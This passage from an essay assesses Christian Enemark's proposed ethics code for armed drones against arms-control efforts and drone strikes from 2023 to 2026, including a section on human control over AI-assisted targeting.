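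One objection is that armed forces depend on obedience. Enemark answers that obedience matters most under fire, when hesitation can get comrades killed. If no friendly forces are in danger, an operator has time to consider whether a strike is justified. But this answer fits badly with Urgent Other-Defence. A state that followed both principles would strike only to protect people in immediate danger, so it would no longer carry out the unhurried strikes on which his defence of refusal depends. An operator might still have good reason to refuse, for instance if a child were standing near the target. The code does not specify who would decide whether the refusal was reasonable.

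### Human Agency and artificial intelligence

Under the principle of Human Agency, humans should have meaningful control over an armed drone's critical functions, which are selecting and engaging targets. The principle is meant to prevent an unjust killing for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Enemark thinks handing these decisions to software would have a worse result, even though it might spare operators from moral injury.

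If an AI system selects the wrong person and the drone kills him, Enemark argues, punishing the software would be meaningless unless it could suffer. It may be unfair to blame the designers if the system adapts to its surroundings in ways they could not foresee, or to blame the commander if he or she had no effective control over it. If nobody is responsible, similar injustices can recur with impunity. Enemark also denies that AI can make moral decisions. It may detect a rifle, but he thinks deciding whether the person carrying it may be killed takes human judgement about who that person is and why he has it.

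The roboticist Ron Arkin expects that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than human soldiers. Supporters point out that machines feel no fear or anger. Enemark replies that this comparison measures machines against people's worst conduct and ignores how much people could improve. He adds that faster weapons could make conflicts escalate more quickly. His argument about blame would still hold if AI made fewer mistakes than people, but a state would then have to decide whether having someone to blame was worth additional innocent deaths. His argument about judgement depends more on what AI can do, and the book considers only narrow systems that each perform a particular function. The University of Southampton lists his 2023 submission to the House of Lords on human-AI interaction among the project's publications.

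The code sets five conditions for meaningful control. A human must have some control over the critical functions, and the system's design must make that human indispensable to them. The human must also be able to intervene in time, must not trust the AI too much, and must be someone who can fairly be blamed. Enemark thinks excessive trust probably explains why operators of the Patriot air defence system failed to override false identifications in some fatal incidents of friendly fire.

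The amount of human control needed depends on the circumstances. In his book, Enemark distinguishes a "green light" arrangement, in which the drone cannot attack until a human approves, from a "red light" arrangement, in which the AI can start an attack and a human can stop it. The table shows which arrangement he would accept in each case.

| Target and setting | Attacking the enemy | Defending the drone | Defending people |
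|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, few people nearby | Red light | Red light | Red light |
| Objects, civilians or friendly forces nearby | Green light | Red light, with more time to intervene | Red light |
| People, few others nearby | Green light | Green light | Red light, with more time to intervene |
| People, civilians or friendly forces nearby | Never | Green light | Green light |
| People, in law enforcement | Never | Never | Green light |

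These permissions are looser than the code in two ways. First, Enemark accepts AI assistance in twelve of the fifteen cases, but seven of those twelve do not involve defending people, so Urgent Other-Defence would rule them out. This need not be a contradiction, since a strike can be under adequate human control and still be wrong for another reason. Second, the red-light cases are harder to reconcile with the code, which requires a human to be "indispensable" to selecting and engaging the target. The human hardly seems indispensable if an attack goes ahead unless someone stops it.

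### High Transparency and accountability

High Transparency requires a state to disclose publicly where, why and how it uses armed drones, and with what effects. It is meant to stop states from using deniable strikes unjustly and escaping the consequences. According to *Towards an Armed Drone Code of Ethics*, a complying state would not assign armed drones to intelligence agencies, so the CIA could not have taken over the killing of al-Awlaki. The state would also publish the laws and policies that govern its strikes. These requirements go well beyond the Joint Declaration's voluntary transparency on exports.

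The exceptions weaken the duty to disclose. States must disclose information only "to the greatest extent possible" while preserving operational security, and they would judge for themselves what security requires. Enemark tries to limit this discretion by allowing them to withhold only details of particular operations, to protect a drone's "immediate capacity" to be used effectively. This suggests most secrecy should end soon after a strike, but he sets no deadline and requires no outside review. The rule about intelligence agencies is firmer because it does not depend on a new judgement about secrecy each time.

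Accountability is not one of the eight principles, although several of them support it. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed a misidentified aid worker and nine members of his family. High Transparency would call for the government to disclose the reasons for such a strike and its effects, and Human Agency would ensure that someone could fairly be blamed. But the code would not oblige the government to investigate, compensate the surviving relatives or punish anyone, and it creates no independent body to which the relatives could appeal. The organisations that criticised the Joint Declaration in 2017 had asked for independent recording of casualties and a procedure for reviewing what states had promised. A government could add both when adapting the code to its own policy, but it could also comply without them.

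## The code beside arms control and drone use since 2023

### Why Enemark chose a code

Enemark proposed a code of ethics because armed drones were spreading quickly and states usually take years to negotiate a treaty. People can write and adopt a code faster than formal law. His version fills one page of simple language because he thinks a code must above all be memorable to influence drone users. States, individuals and non-government groups can all adopt it, and a government can adapt it to local conditions. It may encourage states to make or amend binding law later. Lawyers call such texts soft law. Enemark's other examples include the Association for Computing Machinery's code for computing professionals, a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity and the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017.

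The code's brevity helps operators more than governments. An operator may well remember eight short principles during a shift, but ministers have lawyers to read longer documents and need to know what a principle means in a disputed case. Speed is also a limited advantage, because a voluntary code changes nothing until drone users adopt it. The Royal Australian Air Force's air power centre published Enemark's summary of the code, which brought it to a military readership but did not commit the air force to any of the principles.

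### The fear that weak standards erode the law

Soft law can do harm if it is weaker than the binding law on the same subject, because a government accused of an unlawful strike can reply that it followed the voluntary standards. Enemark acknowledges this concern about any standards that states might agree among themselves. In 2020 Agnès Callamard, then a UN rapporteur, suggested that academics and civil society should help decide what "responsible use" means, and Enemark offers the code as one way to involve them.

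The code is mostly stricter than existing law, so the objection does not apply to it as written. The danger comes from Enemark's recommendation that states adopt the code "or an amended version". A government could delete Urgent Other-Defence, which limits strikes to protecting people in immediate danger, and still say it had a code of ethics for drones.

Article 36's *Drones in the Use of Force* (2018) argued for an international process instead. Appeals to obey existing law have achieved little because a small minority of governments dispute what it requires. Article 36 wanted states to discuss the harm drones had done to communities and then set limits on both use and possession. The resulting commitments could cover surveillance, casualty recording, victims' rights and independent oversight. Article 36 also warned that the export standards then under negotiation might be lower than what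 states had already promised elsewhere.

Article 36 did not insist on a treaty and accepted that the process might end in a legal prohibition, a politically binding code of conduct or a declaration, so it disagrees with Enemark less about legal form than about who decides. Under his proposal, each government adopts and adapts the code alone, whereas Article 36 wanted governments to accept the same limits together. Other states can hold a government to an agreed standard, although such a standard is harder to reach.

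The Dutch peace organisation PAX asks more of individual states than Enemark does. In *Informal roundtable meeting on military drones in Africa*, Muñoz, Pol and Zwijnenburg recommend that a state publish the legal and factual grounds for each counter-terrorism strike, along with the number and identities of the dead. They also recommend that it investigate every allegation of unlawful death promptly and independently, publish the results, and give victims access to courts and reparation. These measures would provide much of the accountability that the code lacks.

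PAX would also forbid states to assist unlawful strikes with logistics or targeting data. The code has no principle on assistance, so it gives governments no guidance on whether to lend their drones. Drone-owning states do help one another. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, for example, Germany agreed to let the Israeli military use German Heron TP drones for operations in Gaza, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). (MALE stands for medium altitude, long endurance, the class that includes the Reaper and the Bayraktar TB2.)

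### What became of the promised standards

The talks that followed the 2016 Joint Declaration produced draft international standards. In 2018 Article 36 described the US-led process as still under way. Muñoz and colleagues report that it then stalled during the first Trump administration, with no known updates. The talks had not included civil society, and the drafters had not acknowledged the harm from earlier drone use. By 2023 Enemark saw almost no diplomatic progress on the meaning of responsible use.

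Rachel Stohl, a critic of the declaration, doubted that anything better would follow, and its subsequent history shows she was right. The recommendations from the PAX meeting still included reviving it. A reason to do so was that the declaration, though it contained no detailed standards, had the support of some of the governments that most needed them. Its African supporters included Mali and Nigeria, both of which later killed civilians in drone strikes.

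The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found no dedicated, binding instrument on armed drones in its review of 2025, *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*. It added that recent multilateral forums had struggled to reach consensus, especially because of the war between Russia and Ukraine.

The need for consensus also hinders the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which concern the same problem as Enemark's principle of Human Agency. Governments have held these talks in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single state can block agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument and report to a review conference in 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The length of the talks supports Enemark's claim that formal law-making is slow, but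 it is weaker evidence that a voluntary code would restrain states that have been unwilling to accept a binding one.

### Exports and possession

The code governs how states use armed drones, but not who may own or sell them. The Joint Declaration, by contrast, dealt mainly with exports. Enemark's approach makes sense if the owner's conduct is what matters morally. But a seller often has much more influence over a buyer before delivery than after.

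Several older arrangements deal with sales. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Regulating and Limiting the Proliferation of Armed Drones* (2020) describes four: the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) of 1987, the voluntary UN Register of Conventional Arms, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Arms Trade Treaty. None has worldwide membership. Muñoz and colleagues list China, Iran, Israel and Pakistan among the important states outside the MTCR or the Wassenaar Arrangement, and recommend updating the MTCR's categories, which do not cover most lethal armed drones.

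The MTCR's strictest rule applies to missiles and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of these "Category I" systems. The United States has loosened its reading of the rule in stages. In 2020 it decided to treat selected large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour as less restricted Category II systems. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reported that the change would cover the Predator and the Reaper.

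On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for advanced military drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft, according to the National Law Review. Reuters (2025) reported that the new policy let the United States sidestep the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. The department said its reviews would still guard against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. The announcement changed American policy but not the MTCR's own guidelines.

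Comparing a Reaper with a fighter ignores the difference behind Enemark's Combined Arms principle, which is that a government that buys Reapers can use them without risking a pilot. The comparison has some logic, since both aircraft return to base and a missile does not, and Enemark's own definition relies on the same distinction.

Controls on smaller drones have also changed. The US government's rule of 14 August 2026 raised the flight time at which national-security controls apply to dual-use drones from 30 minutes to three hours, but tightened controls on exports to some countries, mainly those under sanctions or embargoes (CPM Defence Network, *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken*, 2026). China's revised controls took effect on 18 November. They are stricter for some higher-risk items and looser for products in common civilian use, according to Chen's article in the state-run Global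 Times, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026).

Turkey is now a more important source of large armed drones than either country. Of the 48 states operating them in March 2025, 23 had first acquired them from Turkey, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). In a policy brief for the Egmont Institute in Brussels, Goxho (2026) writes that Turkey attaches no human rights conditions to its military sales to African states. She reports that in January 2022 a Turkish-made drone bombed a school compound sheltering displaced people at Dedebit in Ethiopia, killing at least 57 civilians. Ethiopia's army chief later gave the head of the manufacturer, Baykar, a national honour.

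Enemark's code would have restrained Ethiopia only if Ethiopia had volunteered to follow it. An exporter could do more by making adoption of such a code a condition of sale, as the Obama administration did with its own "principles of proper use" in 2015. The code does not propose such a condition, though it would allow one.

### The growing number of users

Enemark reported that 14 states had carried out drone strikes and then, in March 2023, that 19 had. The number has kept rising. Drone Wars UK's *States With MALE-type Armed Drones* (2024) marks 22 states as having carried out strikes by February 2024. Drone Wars UK's November 2026 survey describes strikes by two more, Djibouti and Niger, bringing the total to at least 24. Congolese forces have also accused Rwanda of a strike, and Niger has accused Chad, which denies it.

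Ownership has grown faster, from 48 states in March 2025 to 54 in the November 2026 survey. In early 2024, Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* reported for the first time that more states had carried out drone strikes inside their own borders (15) than abroad (12). Enemark's main examples, by contrast, were American strikes abroad. These counts exclude one-way attack drones, and so omit most of the drones used in the largest current war.

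### Small drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's Bayraktars fit Enemark's definition of an armed drone, but they have almost never been sighted since August 2022. The Ukrainian and Russian armies now rely on cheap first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera and usually crashes into the target. Goxho reports that Ukraine expected to make seven million drones in 2026, and that drones cause around three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties. Similar weapons have spread to other wars. Just Security's *Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* (2025) estimates that drone attacks in conflicts worldwide rose from 4,525 in 2023 to 19,704 in 2024.

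By April 2025, short-range drones had killed nearly 400 civilians in the war in Ukraine and wounded more than 2,600, overwhelmingly in Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory. Civilian casualties from these drones more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026). Just Security accuses the Russian military of targeting civilians directly. International humanitarian law already forbids this without exception, so the problem is enforcement, and a stricter ethical code would add little.

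SIPRI partly supports Enemark's exclusion of self-destroying drones, observing that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles. But the pilot of a first-person-view drone may follow one person and watch him until impact, and sees much the same thing whether or not the drone survives the attack. This closeness led Enemark to worry about moral injury and to propose Operator Discretion.

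If the code were extended to these drones, Combined Arms would change nothing, since both countries already have large armies in the field. Urgent Other-Defence would permit a Ukrainian pilot to stop soldiers advancing on a trench. It would probably forbid attacks like the covert Ukrainian operation that damaged more than 40 aircraft deep inside Russia, unless those aircraft were about to take part in an attack. Military aircraft are lawful targets, and an invaded country would have good reason to reject a principle that protected them until take-off. The war therefore strengthens the doubt that Urgent Other-Defence can serve as a general rule for warfare.

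### The American boat strikes

In early September 2025, US forces killed 11 people in a small boat in the Caribbean. Officials alleged that members of the Tren de Aragua gang were using the boat to carry drugs. President Trump shared drone footage of the attack, although the government had not confirmed that a drone carried it out. Several legal experts called the attack "manifestly unlawful", according to Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians*. Airwars, which records civilian harm, classifies an attack on a boat on 3 October as a drone strike. That attack reportedly killed four men.

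The Washington Post's *Here’s where Trump has ordered U.S. military strikes in his second term* (2026) counted seven countries where Trump had ordered strikes in twelve months, in addition to the campaign against boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific.

The Binary Classification principle would restrict drones to conflict zones and domestic law enforcement. Ordinary drug smuggling at sea fits neither category, but in October 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels. If a government may classify its own violence, it can comply with the principle by declaring an armed conflict, and the code does not name anyone to dispute that declaration.

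Urgent Other-Defence is more useful here because it applies whether or not there is a war. Men carrying drugs in a boat do not pose an immediate threat of death or serious injury to anyone, so the strikes violated Urgent Other-Defence on the officials' own account. If the campaign was law enforcement, Graduated Response would also have required an attempt to stop the boats by less violent means, since authorities can often intercept and arrest suspects at sea.

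The government's record on High Transparency is mixed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the October strike on social media the same day, while the CIA had kept its campaign in Pakistan covert. Enemark expected secrecy to help states escape the consequences of unjust strikes. But a government that expects no serious consequences may have little reason for secrecy, and may even want publicity. Disclosure would still help outsiders if it included the evidence against the people killed, because under High Transparency states should explain why they strike as well as where.

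### Nigeria and the lessons of earlier deaths

In April 2026 the Nigerian Air Force confirmed a drone attack on what it called a "terrorist enclave" near the abandoned village of Jilli, in Yobe state. Local and human rights organisations say the attack killed at least 100 civilians. Drone Wars UK also records a strike in January 2023 that killed 39 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch, and one in December 2023 that killed at least 85 people at a religious festival. The president ordered an investigation into the December strike.

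Nigeria is fighting an insurgency on its own territory, with troops on the ground, so it could plausibly claim to satisfy Binary Classification and Combined Arms. From the official description, the target of the Jilli strike appears to have been a base rather than an attack in progress. If so, the strike did not meet Urgent Other-Defence. The air force partly met High Transparency by admitting the attack, but its claim that it hit a terrorist target does not explain the reported civilian deaths.

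Enemark argues that past deaths oblige a government to take ever greater precautions. Of his arguments, this one best fits Nigeria's record, but he did not make it a principle of the code. Nigeria had ample reason for such precautions after 2023. The code would require it to disclose the deaths but does not explicitly require it to change its methods because of them. Experts at the PAX meeting had already linked targeting errors in Nigeria to poor understanding of particular regions and recommended that the government write a national policy on drones. Enemark wants states to put his code into such a policy, and a duty to learn from earlier deaths would be an obvious addition.

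### Unidentified and non-state users

Two decades ago, investigators could confidently attribute a drone strike in Somalia to the United States. Turkish, Emirati and Somali forces now use drones there too, as do al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State. In September 2026, a drone strike on the home of a prominent Somali opposition figure set off large protests. High Transparency could help to identify who was responsible for such an attack, but only if all the governments operating there disclosed their strikes, because disclosure by one government would at most rule out that government.

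Armed groups present a further difficulty. In Sudan, drones caused nearly three-quarters of the civilian deaths that UN human rights monitors documented in the first ten months of 2026, according to Global Rift. The Rapid Support Forces, one of the two main sides, are not a state and have no air force, but foreign backers have supplied them with drones. In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, Allen (2026) argues that easier access to drones has given non-state groups an advantage. Enemark sees it as an advantage of codes that non-government groups can adopt them too. But a force that bombs displacement camps is unlikely to adopt one voluntarily, and the code's principles do not cover the governments that arm it unless they use the drones themselves.
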